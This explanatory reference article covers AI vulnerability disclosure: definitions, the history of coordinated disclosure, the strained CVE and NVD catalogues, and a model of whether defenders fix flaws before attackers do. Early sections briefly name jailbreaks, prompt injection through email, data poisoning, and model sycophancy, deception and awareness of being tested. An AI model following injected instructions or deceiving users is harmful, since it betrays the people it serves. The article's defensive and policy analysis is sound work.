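# Governing AI Vulnerabilities Before They Are Exploited

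## What counts as a vulnerability in an AI system, and what acting before exploitation means

An AI vulnerability is a weakness in an AI system that someone could deliberately use to cause harm. It may be a programming error in the software that runs a model, or wording that gets a chatbot to help with something its developer wanted it to refuse. For some thirty years, software companies have dealt with weaknesses in ordinary programs through coordinated vulnerability disclosure (CVD), in which an outsider who finds a weakness reports it privately, the company prepares a fix, and the details become public afterwards. AI developers, independent researchers and governments are now trying to build something comparable for AI. How well it can work depends on the kind of weakness and how long they have before an attacker uses it.

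### Flaws, hazards, vulnerabilities and incidents

The terms for such weaknesses come from several professions and overlap. Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) surveyed twelve systems for reporting problems with AI and built their own. Their paper, *FLARE-AI*, first sets out four terms. The examples in the right-hand column involve a hypothetical AI assistant that serves customers at a pharmacy.

| Term | Meaning in *FLARE-AI* | Example |
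|---|---|---|
| Flaw | Conditions or behaviours that allow a breach of a stated or unstated policy on safety, security or other undesirable effects | Either of the two weaknesses below |
| Hazard | Conditions that may lead to an incident (safety engineers' term) | The assistant sometimes confuses two drugs with similar names |
| Vulnerability | Conditions that may lead to an incident (security professionals' term) | A customer can talk the assistant into accepting a forged prescription |
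| Incident | A real event that has resulted in harm, loss or a policy violation | A patient has received the wrong drug |

Hazard and vulnerability have the same definition, apart from the note on who uses the word. The useful difference between them is intent, which Longpre and colleagues restore by asking at the start of their form whether the flaw has already caused harm and whether someone with bad intent could use it. If both answers are yes, it is a security incident, and if both are no, it is a hazard. A flaw that has caused harm without any ill will is a real-world incident. A flaw that a malicious person could use, but that has not yet caused harm, is a vulnerability. It remains a vulnerability after the first attack, and "exploitation" refers to the attack itself.

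The broad sense of "flaw" comes from an older definition by the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), a group at Carnegie Mellon University that helps researchers and software makers handle vulnerabilities. CERT/CC defines a vulnerability as conditions or behaviours that allow the violation of an explicit or implicit security policy. *On managing vulnerabilities in AI/ML systems* (Spring, Galyardt and colleagues, 2020) applies that definition to machine learning, and Longpre and colleagues use nearly the same wording but extend the policy beyond security. Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), the catalogue whose numbers the industry uses to track vulnerabilities, defines a vulnerability more narrowly, as a weakness whose exploitation damages the confidentiality, integrity or availability of a component.

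Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee (2024) point out in *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* that many serious reports of bias in AI models do not fit that wording. They proposed defining a flaw as any unexpected model behaviour outside the defined intent and scope of the design. The developer usually defines that intent and scope, so a company that describes its model's purpose vaguely has fewer flaws to answer for. Vagueness is less of a defence against a claim that the company breached an unstated policy, but such a breach is also harder to prove.

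Whether a flaw counts as a vulnerability depends partly on who calls it one. Under the CVE rules that Spring and colleagues quote, an issue is a vulnerability whenever the product's owner considers it one. If an outsider reports a new problem with harmful effects, the body that assigns CVE numbers may, but need not, treat it as a vulnerability. Spring and colleagues add that in 2020, US federal civilian agencies in practice had to patch only flaws with a CVE number. Organisations could therefore leave an AI flaw without a number out of their routine repair decisions, however dangerous it was.

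### Where a weakness can sit

Every AI model runs inside ordinary software, which has ordinary bugs. TensorFlow, a popular library for building models, has had buffer overflows, errors in which a program writes more data to a block of memory than the block can hold. Spring and colleagues cite one as a case that the existing system handles without difficulty. The bug has a CVE number, and an engineer can fix the code.

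Other weaknesses lie in the model itself or in the safeguards around it. A jailbreak gets a model to give help that its safeguards should block, and a universal jailbreak works across a wide range of harmful requests. In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in material that the model reads. For example, an assistant summarising someone's email might follow an instruction in a stranger's message against the user's wishes. An attacker may also poison a model's training data so that the finished model misbehaves in circumstances the attacker chooses.

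These cases may involve no faulty code, and it can be hard to say whether there is a flaw at all. Cattell and colleagues give the example of a spam filter. Everyone expects it to miss some spam, so a report of one missed email is of little use, and even thousands may only lead to an update of the training data. But a report of an easy, repeatable way around the filter is very useful. At the other extreme, a developer cannot accept some failures even once. The catalogues have treated weaknesses in machine-learning models inconsistently. One that could let outsiders build a copy of the model in Proofpoint's email security system received a CVE number, the first for a problem caused by a machine-learning model. Another, in Cylance's malware detector, got a public note from CERT/CC but no CVE number.

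An AI system can behave harmfully without being attacked. For example, a chatbot may agree with whatever its users believe, even when a user is in a mental-health crisis and is developing delusions. Researchers call this tendency sycophancy. It can occur even when the software around the model works as its engineers intended.

A single problem can involve weaknesses in two of these places. One CVE entry from 2023 describes an attack through a language model that let the attacker run code on someone else's machine. An engineer can remove the software's ability to run such code without knowing how to make the model ignore the attacker. This is one reason it helps to ask where a weakness is before asking who should fix it.

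### Flaws without a fix

The nonprofit AI evaluator Transluce uses a different definition in its *Responsible Disclosure Policy*, issued in August 2026. The policy counts a reproducible weakness as a security vulnerability only if people widely agree that it is undesirable, malicious actors could exploit it to do concrete harm in the near term, and a specific, feasible technical fix exists. Conventional security bugs generally qualify, as do a small minority of safeguard weaknesses, such as universal jailbreaks and gaps that bear on offensive hacking or biological capabilities. Transluce classes most other model problems as behavioural flaws, including sycophancy, manipulation, deception and a model's awareness that it is being tested.

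Because of this distinction, Transluce generally tells the developer about a security vulnerability before publishing it, but decides case by case whether to do so for behavioural flaws. This approach is sound because publishing a jailbreak lets attackers use it, whereas reporting that a chatbot flatters people gives attackers very little and may help customers choose a better product.

Sycophancy shows why so many AI flaws fail the condition about a fix. Even if a swindler exploited it, supplying the attacker it otherwise lacks, there would be no faulty line of code to rewrite. Cattell and colleagues write that a developer can respond to a problem in a model by retraining it, modifying its architecture or redefining its purpose. Each is a large undertaking, unlike a patch that a company could promise by the end of next month. Transluce allows for flaws that are unsolved scientific problems,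 with no feasible mitigation in the near term.

How many flaws count as security vulnerabilities under Transluce's definition depends on what "fix" means. Spring and colleagues use the word for removing the vulnerable code or retiring the system. They call it a mitigation when the weakness remains but is made harder to exploit, for instance by filtering inputs. A safety classifier, a smaller AI system that checks requests and answers and blocks dangerous ones, is therefore a mitigation. Transluce lists universal jailbreaks as security vulnerabilities, which it could hardly do if it used "fix" as strictly, so its use of the word presumably covers a good filter.

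The condition also makes the label depend on how a developer releases a model. A company that runs a model on its own servers can add a new filter. Once the company has published the model's weights, the numbers that make up the model, anyone can run a copy without the filter. Transluce lists open-weight models among the systems where a patch may not be feasible. The same jailbreak could then count as a security vulnerability in one product but not in another.

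Counting only fixable weaknesses as vulnerabilities is reasonable for deciding when to publish, because there is little point in keeping quiet while waiting for a repair that is not coming. But it would be a poor general definition, because it would leave out exploitable weaknesses that defenders cannot repair, which are the worst kind. It is better to treat the existence of a fix as a separate fact about a vulnerability.

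### The timeline, and where "before exploitation" lies

In the simplest case, a developer introduces a vulnerability without noticing, someone finds and reports it, the developer prepares a fix, the fix goes into use, and the public learns the details. Exploitation can begin at any point after the vulnerability is introduced. In *Exploited Before It Was Fixed?*, Bonhomme and Dulaunoy (2026) start from a 2015 framework that names nine dates, including separate ones for when the vendor (the software's maker) hears of the problem and when it acknowledges the report. The framework has a date for the publication of an exploit, meaning a working method of attack, but none for the first actual attack, so Bonhomme and Dulaunoy added one.

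CERT/CC's *CVD Case State Model Introduction* describes a vulnerability's status with six yes-or-no facts: whether the vendor knows about it, whether a fix is ready, whether the fix is in place, whether the public knows, whether an exploit is public, and whether anyone has observed attacks. The vendor must know about the vulnerability before it can have a fix ready, and the fix must be ready before anyone can deploy it. Publication and attacks may come early or late. CERT/CC's *On the Desirability of Possible Histories* rates attacks before the vendor knows about the vulnerability as a bad outcome, and a fix in place before any attack as a very good one.

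Acting before exploitation, in the full sense, means the second of those outcomes. A report that reaches the developer in time is progress, as is a fix that nobody has yet installed, but users are still exposed. Let *F* be the moment when defenders find the vulnerability, *R* the remediation time (from that discovery to a working fix in use) and *E* the moment of first exploitation. Defenders are first if

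*F* + *R* < *E*.

Defenders can improve their chances of fixing a vulnerability before attackers exploit it by searching earlier or repairing faster, but a slow repair can cancel the benefit of finding it early. A vulnerability is a zero-day if attackers exploit it while those able to fix it still do not know about it.

Remediation time depends partly on who runs the software. People who install a program themselves must hear about a fix and apply it before they are protected. *Events in a Vulnerability Lifecycle*, from CERT/CC, explains that a vendor running the program as a service can deploy a finished fix without announcing it. Most consumer AI models are services of this kind, which should help their developers. But Cattell and colleagues point out that users cannot tell which version they are using, and that nobody outside can reproduce a problem after it is repaired.

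A published exploit is easy to confuse with an attack, and doing so badly distorts counts of exploited vulnerabilities. In a first measurement, Bonhomme and Dulaunoy found that 40% of their exploitation dates were actually the dates when exploit code was published. After they corrected this, the number of vulnerabilities apparently exploited before disclosure fell from 458 to 86.

Exploitation also varies in scale, so a fix that comes too late to stop the first attacker may still prevent most of the damage. Bonhomme and Dulaunoy recount a 2012 study by Leyla Bilge and Tudor Dumitraş, who searched data from 11 million computers and identified 18 vulnerabilities that attackers had used before disclosure, for 312 days on average. After the vulnerabilities became public, the volume of attacks rose by up to five orders of magnitude. This increase explains the worry about full disclosure, which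 *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"* (2025) defines as the finder telling the public everything at once, possibly before any mitigation exists. Coordinated disclosure puts an embargo, an agreed period of secrecy, between the private report and publication.

Counting the cases in which the vendor knew about a vulnerability before attacks began would overstate how well defenders do. CERT/CC calculates that if chance alone determined each next event in its model, the vendor would know before attacks began in three out of four cases. A fix would be in place before the public knew about the vulnerability in fewer than one in 25, so that outcome is a much better sign of skill.

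For ordinary software, most of the dates needed to tell whether anyone acted before exploitation are missing. Bonhomme and Dulaunoy examined 3,758 vulnerabilities with evidence of exploitation, as of November 2026. They could date public disclosure for 98% of them, a patch for 15.7%, and a report to the vendor for none. In 59 cases the evidence of a patch came after the evidence of exploitation, by a median of 7.6 days, but most of those exploitation dates are when a catalogue listed the vulnerability, and the attacks may have begun much earlier. Longpre and colleagues judge flaw reporting for AI to be decades behind flaw reporting for software, so there is no reason to expect better dates for AI.

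### Anticipatory governance

The aim of dealing with a technology's problems before they do harm predates AI safety, and scholars of science policy call it anticipatory governance. *The Anticipatory Governance of Emerging Technologies* (Guston, 2010) describes it as a capacity spread through society to manage new technologies "while such management is still possible". Guston was writing about nanotechnology. In 2003 the US Congress had required research on its social effects, and the National Science Foundation then funded a centre at Arizona State University to do it.

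Guston separates anticipation from prediction. He traces "anticipation" to Latin roots that mean taking hold of something beforehand, and he wants the ability to cope with several plausible futures. In his scheme, foresight means constructing such futures. His centre wrote scenarios and had scientists check them for technical errors. Engagement brings researchers together with the public, as a citizens' forum on human enhancement did at six US sites in 2008. Integration puts social scientists into laboratories to work alongside engineers. Guston argues that these have to go together, since a forum needs scenarios to discuss and researchers need to know what the public values. At least one group of scientists changed the focus of its research after a scenario workshop. The group was developing a device to diagnose disease before symptoms appear.

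Guston sees a wide middle ground between letting a technology develop unchecked and banning it, including licences, liability rules, standards, testing regimes and codes of conduct. The handling of AI vulnerabilities belongs there. He acknowledged that his centre had shown a national citizens' forum was possible but could not settle who would run one to influence policy. His *Understanding 'anticipatory governance'* (2014) answers critics who thought nanotechnology too indistinct to govern in advance. That objection is weaker for a jailbreak that anyone can reproduce than for weaknesses in models that do not exist yet.

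Perset, Aranda and Rispal (2025), in *Steering AI's Future*, applied the idea to AI for the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD). The OECD's framework has five elements: guiding values, strategic intelligence, stakeholder engagement, agile regulation and international co-operation. Strategic intelligence comes closest to a search for vulnerabilities. It includes scanning news, social media and research for weak signals of trouble, and the OECD runs an AI Incidents Monitor that sorts press reports of AI incidents and hazards. Perset and colleagues concede that reliance on the press probably makes the picture incomplete and unrepresentative. More fundamentally, a weakness that nobody has used seldom makes the news, so such a monitor will tend to detect it after the harm. The OECD's expert group on AI futures looks ahead, but some entries in its list of 38 potential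 risks, such as "increasingly sophisticated malicious cyber activity", are too broad for an engineer to patch.

For vulnerabilities, the practical question is whether defenders can find a weakness and get a fix into use before an attacker exploits it. In *Is Finding Security Holes a Good Idea*, Eric Rescorla described the same aim for ordinary software as an effort to "find the vulnerabilities before the bad guys do", then set out to test whether that effort had any measurable effect.

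The success of acting before exploitation is hard to measure. Katzman, Dillahunt and Green (2025), in *Anticipation Is More Than Prediction*, observe that when people prevent a harm they foresaw, their forecast turns out wrong even though the process worked. They would therefore judge the process by how people searched and what they did with what they found. That is sensible advice for a developer reviewing its own work, but it does not help an outsider distinguish a weakness that defenders fixed just in time from one that no attacker would have found.

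## How software security came to disclose and patch flaws

In the 1980s, someone who found a security flaw in a widely used program had no obvious place to report it, and a vendor that received a report had little reason to fix the flaw quickly. Today's procedures developed over the next three decades, usually after something had gone wrong. People now designing ways to report AI flaws mostly start from these procedures, so this section explains which problem each was meant to solve and how well it did so.

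### The Morris worm and the first coordinator

On 2 November 1988 Robert Tappan Morris, a graduate student at Cornell, released a worm, a program that copied itself across the early internet. It infected up to 6,000 computers within hours, according to *Computer Security* (1989), a report by GAO, the US Congress's audit agency. University experts cleared it from most sites within two days. The worm did no permanent damage, but GAO warned that a few changes to it could have made the harm widespread.

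The experts had worked without any organisation to support them. A friend of Morris posted anonymous instructions for stopping the worm, but they arrived too late to help, partly because sites had cut their mail connections to protect themselves. GAO's *November 1988 Internet Computer Virus and the Vulnerability of National Telecommunications Networks* (1989) lists weaknesses that helped the worm spread, including the lack of a central point for security, poor security at individual sites, and trouble resolving software problems.

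William Scherlis, an official at the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which had funded the network, later called the worm the point "when scale overtook trust". As Communications of the ACM recounts, he and his colleague Stephen Squires sent the agency's head a confidential memo proposing a team on duty around the clock. DARPA acted quickly, and the Computer Emergency Response Team, whose coordination centre is CERT/CC, started at Carnegie Mellon University on 14 November. DARPA (1988) announced it in December as a prototype for similar teams in other computing communities.

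### Secrecy, full disclosure and the deadline

At first, CERT/CC passed reports to vendors in confidence, set no deadline for a fix, and published a warning only when one was ready. Researchers complained that vendors did nothing about reports for months or years while nobody outside could object. In 1993 some of them started using Bugtraq, a new mailing list where anyone could publish the full details of a flaw, sometimes with working attack code.

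Supporters of full disclosure argued that a vendor loses little when attackers break into its customers' systems, so it will fix flaws only under public pressure. They added that users who know about a flaw can at least switch off the affected feature, and that attackers may already know about it. Vendors replied that publication helps many attackers who could never have found the flaw themselves. In 2001, after several damaging worms had used published flaws, Scott Culp of Microsoft made the vendors' case in an essay called *It's Time to End Information Anarchy*.

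Both sides had a point, and the compromise was to keep flaws secret for a fixed time. In 2000 a researcher known as Rain Forest Puppy published a policy that gave vendors five working days to respond to a report. That year CERT/CC adopted a policy of normally publishing flaws 45 days after the first report, whether or not a patch existed. O'Reilly's *CERT's Current Process* calls the practice controversial. People called the compromise "responsible disclosure" until Microsoft began promoting the word "coordinated" in 2010, partly because the older name implied that anyone who published early was irresponsible.

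Some vendors began paying for reports of flaws, which gave finders another reason to go to them. Netscape ran an early bug bounty in 1995 for a test version of its browser, but few companies followed for years. Mozilla began paying $500 for serious flaws in 2004, Google started a programme in 2010, and Microsoft started one in 2013 after long resisting the idea.

The deadline became much harder to ignore in 2014, when Google set up Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in Google's products and other companies'. It gave every vendor 90 days and then published the details. In January 2015 it released details of a Windows flaw two days before Microsoft's scheduled patch, although Microsoft had asked it to wait. A less rigid deadline would have protected Windows users by keeping the flaw secret for two more days. The next month Google added a grace period of up to 14 days for vendors about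 to release a fix. But a deadline that the finder extends whenever a vendor asks would put little pressure on anyone.

By then the procedure had international standards. ISO/IEC 29147 covers a vendor's dealings with the outside world, such as receiving reports and publishing advisories. ISO/IEC 30111 covers the vendor's internal work, from checking a report to releasing a fix. Neither sets a single deadline for everyone.

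### One flaw from discovery to patch

Suppose a researcher discovers that an attacker could use a specially made picture to take over any program that uses a particular free image library. If all goes well, the following happens.

1. The finder confirms the problem, writes down how to reproduce it and sends this privately to the library's maintainers, who are the vendor here.
2. The vendor acknowledges the report, repeats the steps and judges how serious the flaw is. The two sides agree on an embargo.
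3. A CVE numbering authority reserves an identifier for the flaw. MeriTalk's *CISA unveils roadmap to modernize CVE program* puts the number of such authorities at more than 460. Many are vendors that number flaws in their own products. MITRE, the nonprofit that runs the catalogue, settles disputes.
4. Other products contain the same library, so the finder or the vendor brings in a coordinator such as CERT/CC. The coordinator informs the other makers and arranges a common publication date. It can also step in when a vendor does not answer.
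5. The vendor writes a patch and checks that it closes the hole without breaking anything else.
6. On the agreed day, the vendor releases the patch with an advisory, and the numbering authority publishes the CVE record. The finder may then publish the technical details.
7. The National Vulnerability Database (NVD), run by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), copies the record within about an hour. Its analysts add details such as a severity score and a machine-readable list of affected versions.
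8. The user's scanning software compares that list with the programs on each machine and raises an alert. An administrator tests the patch and installs it.

For most of the system's history, nobody in this chain could force the next person to act. Governments have since made parts of the process compulsory. For example, Cattell and colleagues note that US civilian agencies must have disclosure policies.

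MITRE launched the CVE catalogue because security tools were giving the same flaw different names. It began in 1999, after the coordinator was set up, with a list of 321 entries. Cattell and colleagues point out that the standard product names, weakness categories and severity scores that users now expect in an NVD entry were formalised only in the mid-2000s. AI had no agreed classification of harms when they wrote in 2024. They think CVE's history suggests that one is achievable, which seems fair, though MITRE was cataloguing faults that engineers could already recognise as faults.

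### Does the threat of publication work?

In *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior*, Arora, Krishnan and colleagues (2010) tested the main claim behind full disclosure. They combined records from CERT/CC and SecurityFocus, the company that hosted Bugtraq, and estimated that once a flaw became public, a vendor that had not yet patched it became nearly two and a half times as likely to do so at any given moment. Vendors also patched severe flaws faster, and open-source vendors were faster than closed-source ones.

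This is good evidence that publication speeds up repair. It is weaker evidence for deadlines, which work because vendors expect publication and want to avoid it. Arora and colleagues also found that vendors responded more slowly to flaws that CERT/CC had not disclosed. This could be because vendors took CERT/CC's deadline seriously, or because CERT/CC picked flaws that vendors would have treated as urgent anyway. The study is observational, and its data come from the early years of the deadline, so the size of the effect may have changed.

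Project Zero's own figures are consistent with this. Google reported in early 2015 that vendors had fixed 154 Project Zero flaws, 85% of them within 90 days. By 2021 vendors took 52 days on average to fix a flaw, down from about 80 days three years earlier. These numbers lack a comparison group, and large vendors were building up their security teams anyway. Still, the figures show that 90 days was a realistic deadline for most conventional flaws.

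Some evidence also supports the vendors' worry about arming attackers, even when a release is well coordinated. Arora, Nandkumar and Telang (2006), in *Does Information Security Attack Frequency Increase with Vulnerability Disclosure?*, found that attacks jumped when a vendor patched a previously secret flaw, and then declined. An attacker can compare the old program with the new one to work out what the vendor repaired, then attack people who have not yet installed the patch.

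### How long users take to install a patch

Users have often been slow to install patches. Rescorla (2003), in *Security Holes... Who Cares?*, identified a set of web servers with serious flaws in OpenSSL, a free library that encrypts internet traffic, and probed them repeatedly after the fix came out in July 2002. Two weeks after the announcement, more than two thirds were still vulnerable. A worm that used one of the flaws appeared in September and prompted another round of patching.

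*The Attack of the Clones* (Nappa et al., 2015) tracked the patching of 1,593 vulnerabilities in ten ordinary programs, such as browsers and document readers, using five years of data from 8.4 million computers. By the time an exploit came out, the median share of vulnerable machines with the patch was at most 14%. Programs that updated themselves did much better, so part of the delay comes from relying on people to install updates.

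Notifying operators directly also leads more of them to patch. In April 2014 researchers disclosed Heartbleed, another OpenSSL flaw, which let attackers read the memory of an estimated 24% to 55% of popular encrypted websites. For *The Matter of Heartbleed*, Durumeric and colleagues (2014) emailed the operators of machines that were still vulnerable weeks later, contacting one randomly chosen group before the other. Before the second group was contacted, 39.5% of the first group had patched, compared with 26.8% of the second. The random assignment makes this stronger evidence than most in the field. However, most of the operators who were warned about this famous flaw did not patch it during the experiment.

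A more recent figure suggests that the delay persists. In Nextgov's *AI is compressing attack timelines. Here's how agencies can respond*, Rob Smith of the software company GitLab says the median organisation takes 361 days to repair half of its open, internet-facing vulnerabilities. Smith does not name a source, and GitLab sells tools for this work, so the number deserves some caution.

Attackers may be getting faster at studying patches. Greig (2026), in *Google: Vulnerability disclosures double to 10,000 per month*, reports that Google's threat researchers counted 141 exploited vulnerabilities in the first eight months of 2026, against 127 in all of 2025. They attribute the rise mainly to rapid attacks with high-risk exploits, and less to an increase in new zero-days. Kelli Vanderlee, one of the analysts, thinks attackers may find it easier to have AI tools examine patches and advisories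 than to look for unknown flaws. If so, delays in installing patches put users at greater risk than they used to.

### Spectre and Meltdown

Coordination is hardest when one flaw affects many companies. On 1 June 2017 Jann Horn of Project Zero reported flaws in computer processors to Intel, AMD and Arm. The flaws, later named Spectre and Meltdown, let one program read another's data and affected most of the world's computers. Chip makers could not deal with them alone, so operating system makers, browser makers and cloud providers also had to change their products.

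The parties planned to publish on 9 January 2018, well beyond the usual 90 days. But Linux developers work largely in public, and outsiders noticed them making large, hurried changes without a convincing explanation. *The Register* reported a flaw in Intel's processors on 2 January, and the companies published the next day.

Seven months of secrecy had left many people unprepared. CERT/CC, which was founded to coordinate such cases, learned of the flaws from the public announcement. It advised users to replace their processors, then withdrew the advice. Intel had not told the US government either, and later explained to members of Congress that it had seen no sign of attacks. Some smaller cloud companies and operating-system projects also learned of the flaws only when the public did. Intel's first updates then caused some computers to restart unexpectedly, and on 22 January the company told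 customers to stop installing them.

The leak shows why vendors hesitate to widen an embargo, since each additional participant makes a leak more likely. But the companies that knew had largely chosen who else to tell, and they thought first of large partners whose help they needed. A neutral coordinator would have had more reason to think of smaller companies. The same problem arises in AI when one flaw affects models from several developers. Longpre and colleagues found that organisations receiving reports of AI flaws do not share them with others by default, so the finder has to notify each developer separately.

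### The shared catalogues and their troubles

Coordination also depends on everyone using the same number for the same flaw. On 15 April 2025 MITRE warned that US government funding for CVE would expire the next day. KrebsOnSecurity's *Funding Expires for Key Cyber Vulnerability Database* (2025) reported that existing records would stay online but MITRE would add no new ones. In its letter, MITRE predicted harm to national databases, security tools and incident response.

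Nextgov's *CISA extends MITRE-backed CVE contract hours before its lapse* (2025) reports that the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the US agency that sponsors CVE, extended the contract that night. The Record's *CISA extends CVE program contract with MITRE* put the old contract at $57.8 million and the extension at 11 months, to March 2026. CISA later said that the problem had been "a contract administration issue", not funding, but MITRE's Yosry Barsoum had thanked the agency for having "identified incremental funding". Either way, a catalogue used worldwide came within hours of freezing because it depended on a single US contract.

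Brumfield (2026), in *CVE program funding secured, easing fears of repeat crisis*, reported in March that CISA and MITRE had renegotiated the contract to remove the looming expiry. According to Brumfield's sources, the programme also appears to have become a protected line in CISA's budget. That is more secure than having to find the money each year, but the funding still comes from one government. The Institute for Security and Technology's *CVE at a Crossroads* argues that other countries should help pay for and run a successor. It also notes that the European Union's vulnerability database is built on CVE numbers, so Europe has no fully separate system to fall back on.

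CVE's more pressing problem now is volume. *CISA's CVE program shake-up* (O'Flaherty, 2026) cites a forecast of 96,000 new records for 2026. By 13 November, the security company VulnCheck had already counted 100,222, according to *100.000 CVEs* (Cornelißen, 2026). Another tracker, whose 2026 count was slightly lower, had recorded 48,150 in all of 2025. VulnCheck's Josh Bressers attributes most of the flood to people searching for flaws with AI.

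In September CISA published a plan to improve the quality of CVE records. *MITRE Acknowledges Inaccurate Publication Timestamps in 87% of Its Recent CVE Records* (Gooding, 2026) reports that MITRE has admitted the errors and intends, in 2027, to shut down the old system that caused them. Anyone trying to work out whether defenders or attackers were first needs accurate timestamps.

The NVD is in worse shape. NIST relies on a contractor for the analysts who add details to CVE records, and the contract lapsed in February 2024. The U.S. Department of Commerce Office of Inspector General's *Evaluation of NIST’s Management of the National Vulnerability Database* (2026) found that managers had known since July 2022 that the contractor could not compete for the renewal, because a larger company had bought it and the contract was reserved for small businesses. CISA, which supplied nearly $3.8 million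 in 2023, about half the database's funding, had also stopped contributing. NIST signed a new contract in May 2024, but the new team was not fully trained until November.

NIST promised to clear the backlog by the end of September 2024. The inspectors calculated that this would have required processing about 6,200 records a month, but even a fully trained team working on nothing else could have processed only about 5,300. The backlog grew from about 13,000 records in June 2024 to more than 27,000 by the end of 2025. The inspectors also checked 226 vulnerabilities that CISA had listed as under attack and found that NIST took longer than one weekday to add the details in 34% of cases. The inspectors set the one-weekday standard themselves, but federal agencies have only two weeks to repair such flaws.

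CISA had meanwhile started its own programme to do much of the same work. The two agencies used the same contractor but did not coordinate, and the inspectors found at least 21,000 duplicated tasks.

In April 2026 NIST (2026) stopped trying to analyse every record. It now gives priority to flaws with the greatest potential for widespread harm and lists the rest as "lowest priority". It moved the backlog of records from before March 2026 into a category called "Not Scheduled" and said it would consider them as resources allow. Analysts had completed nearly 42,000 records in 2025, 45% more than in any earlier year, but still fell behind. Harold Booth of NIST told a conference that "our ability to keep up is just not there", as Infosecurity Magazine's *NIST Drops NVD Enrichment for Pre-March 2026 Vulnerabilities* (2026) reported.

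NIST was right to prioritise. Even the inspectors' figure of 5,300 records a month comes to fewer than 64,000 a year, far below the number now arriving. But the choice puts users at a disadvantage if their software is not on the priority list. CISA stopped producing machine-readable lists of affected products in December 2024, which left NIST as the only federal source. When NIST does not supply a list, a scanner that depends on it may never raise the alert, and the administrator may not learn that a patch is available. In August NIST asked the public for ideas on modernising the database (Poireault, 2026, *NIST Seeks Public Input on AI-Ready NVD Modernization*). Until it finds a faster method, even an AI flaw that gets a CVE number could still be given the lowest priority.

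## When defenders can be first: discovery rates, repair times and the number of flaws left

How often defenders get a fix into use before an attacker finds the same vulnerability depends on how fast each side finds flaws, how long repairs take and how many flaws there are. The evidence on these quantities is patchy and comes mostly from ordinary software, but it narrows the range of plausible values.

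### A formula for one flaw

The formula below was devised for this reference as an illustration, and the rates in the examples are invented. Suppose a program has an unknown flaw, which attackers find at a constant rate *a* and defenders at a constant rate *d*, both per year. At a rate of 1, a search takes a year on average, though any single search may be much shorter or longer. As before, *R* is the remediation time.

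Defenders must first find the flaw before attackers do. The chance of that is *d*/(*d* + *a*), so if they search twice as fast, they are first two times out of three. Attackers must then fail to find the flaw during the repair. With a constant rate, the time they have already spent searching does not bring them any closer, and the chance that they find nothing for a further time *R* is exp(−*aR*), where exp(*x*) means the number *e*, about 2.718, raised to the power *x*. Multiplying the two gives the chance that the fix comes first:

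*P* = *d*/(*d* + *a*) × exp(−*aR*)

| Example | *d* | *a* | *R* | Chance that the fix comes first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 2 | 1 | 90 days | 52% |
| Only defenders search ten times faster | 20 | 1 | 90 days | 74% |
| Both sides search ten times faster | 20 | 10 | 90 days | 6% |
| Both sides search ten times faster, and repair takes 3 days | 20 | 10 | 3 days | 61% |

If AI helps both sides find flaws ten times faster but repairs still take 90 days, the defenders' chance drops from 52% to 6%, although they still search twice as fast as the attackers. Attackers now need about five weeks on average to find the flaw, so they usually find it during the repair. To get back to 52%, defenders would have to finish the repair in nine days.

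Faster search cannot make up for slow repair, or the other way round. In the starting example, defenders who found the flaw instantly would still lose 22% of the time, because attackers could find it during the 90 days the repair takes. If defenders instead repaired the flaw instantly but found it no sooner, attackers would still find it first a third of the time.

Defenders are much less likely to fix every flaw first when there are many. Suppose a system has ten independent flaws like the one in the last row. Defenders will fix about six of them first on average, but the chance that they fix all ten first is under 1%. To have an even chance of fixing all ten first, they would need a 93% chance on each flaw, which means searching about 14 times as fast as attackers even if repairs took no time. How much this matters depends on what an attacker can do with a single flaw. One good jailbreak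 may be enough to get past a chatbot's safeguards, whereas an intruder in a company's network often needs to exploit several flaws one after another.

Defenders can improve their odds by starting earlier. If they search for a time *H* before attackers have any access, and *H* is at least as long as *R*, the chance becomes

*P* = 1 − *a*/(*a* + *d*) × exp(−*d*(*H* − *R*))

A 30-day head start raises the chance in the last row from 61% to 92%, and the chance of fixing all ten flaws first from under 1% to about 45%. An AI developer has such a head start on any model it has not yet released. In April 2026, Anthropic gave selected software makers a similar head start by letting them use its model Claude Mythos Preview to look for flaws in their own products.

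### Where the assumptions fail

The formula treats the two searches as independent, but a new tool or a published idea may lead both sides to search the same part of a program in the same month. Attackers are then especially likely to find a flaw just after defenders have found it, and the formula overestimates the defenders' chances. It also assumes constant discovery rates, but some flaws are easy to find and others stay hidden for decades, so one average rate describes neither kind well.

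Attackers study patches, so *a* rises when one comes out. The formula also assumes that a fix comes into use on a single date, although users install patches at very different speeds. And it assumes that the fix works, but a developer may block one jailbreak without removing the underlying flaw, so that a slightly different version still works.

The formula is too pessimistic in one respect, because it counts a flaw as exploited as soon as attackers find it. Attackers still have to turn the flaw into a working attack, and they may save that attack for a valuable target. The formula also ignores flaws that attackers would never have found. If *a* is close to zero, the fix almost always comes first but prevents very little harm.

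### How often two people find the same flaw

Attackers do not publish what they find, so nobody can measure *a* directly. Researchers have instead looked at how often people working independently find the same flaw. In a 2004 mailing-list discussion of *Is Finding Security Holes a Good Idea*, Eric Rescorla argued that if a well-meaning finder keeps quiet about a flaw, it does no harm until attackers find it themselves or someone else discloses it. He suspected that well-meaning finders and attackers find largely separate sets of flaws, which would support the vendors' case against full disclosure.

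Thor Lancelot Simon, another participant, replied that long experience had taught him the opposite. Later in the *Is Finding Security Holes a Good Idea* thread, Rescorla agreed that the extent of rediscovery was an open question that deserved more study.

Two studies in 2017 gave quite different answers. Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart of the RAND Corporation, a US research organisation, obtained data on more than 200 zero-day exploits that a private group had collected between 2002 and 2016. In *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, they estimated that outsiders found and disclosed about 5.7% of the vulnerabilities in such a stockpile within a year. Exploits lasted an average of 6.9 years before the vulnerability became public. The group typically needed only about three weeks to turn a vulnerability into a working exploit, so this step gives defenders little extra time.

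Trey Herr, Bruce Schneier and Christopher Morris studied more than 4,300 vulnerabilities in the Chrome and Firefox browsers, the Android operating system and the encryption library OpenSSL. They reported in *Taking Stock* that 15% to 20% were discovered independently at least twice within a year. For Android alone, the share was 13.9% within 60 days, about 20% within 90 days and just over 21% within 120 days.

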